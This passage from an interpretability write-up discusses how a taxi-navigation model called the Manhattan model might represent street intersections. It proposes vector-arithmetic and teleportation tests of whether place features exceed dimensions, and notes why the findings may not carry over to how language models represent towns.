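Vector arithmetic could test whether a model represents each intersection as the sum of an avenue and a street. If it does, subtracting the vector for Fifth Avenue and 34th Street from the one for Fifth and 42nd, then adding the one for Seventh and 34th, should give a result close to the vector for Seventh and 42nd. If each intersection instead has its own unrelated direction, the result would be almost perpendicular to that vector.

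For a more general test, researchers could predict each intersection's vector from its coordinates, legal moves, avenue and street, using a rule fitted to other intersections. They could then teleport the taxi using only the predicted part of the vector, and again using only the remainder. If the predicted part works as well as the full vector, the model needs few features specific to individual intersections. If the remainder is stable across separate sets of rides and changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, that would be much stronger evidence for thousands of separate features.

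For now, the Manhattan model is the clearest example of overlapping place representations causing errors. The evidence that it has more place features than dimensions is weaker.

### What doesn't carry over to language models

The Manhattan model trains on turns, and almost every prediction depends on its exact position. If it confuses two intersections, the next turn it predicts may be illegal. Predicting prose rarely requires such precision. A model that mistakes Swansea for Cardiff will still complete "is a city in the country of" correctly, so training puts less pressure on it to distinguish the two. By analogy with legal moves, a language model might give similar vectors to places that are followed by the same words, wherever they are on the map.

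Each intersection also appears far more often in the training data than most towns do in text. The training set has about 4.7 billion tokens, or roughly a million for each intersection. A small town may be too rare in ordinary text for a language model to represent it with a direction.

Finally, the taxi is at only one intersection at a time and its world contains only navigation, so the experiment can't show what happens when a sentence compares Cardiff with Lima, or whether place features overlap with features for tax or rugby. To study this in a language model, researchers could teleport a few hundred towns in ordinary sentences, ask questions whose answers identify each town exactly, and compare the wrong answers with the overlap that remains after removing shared features.
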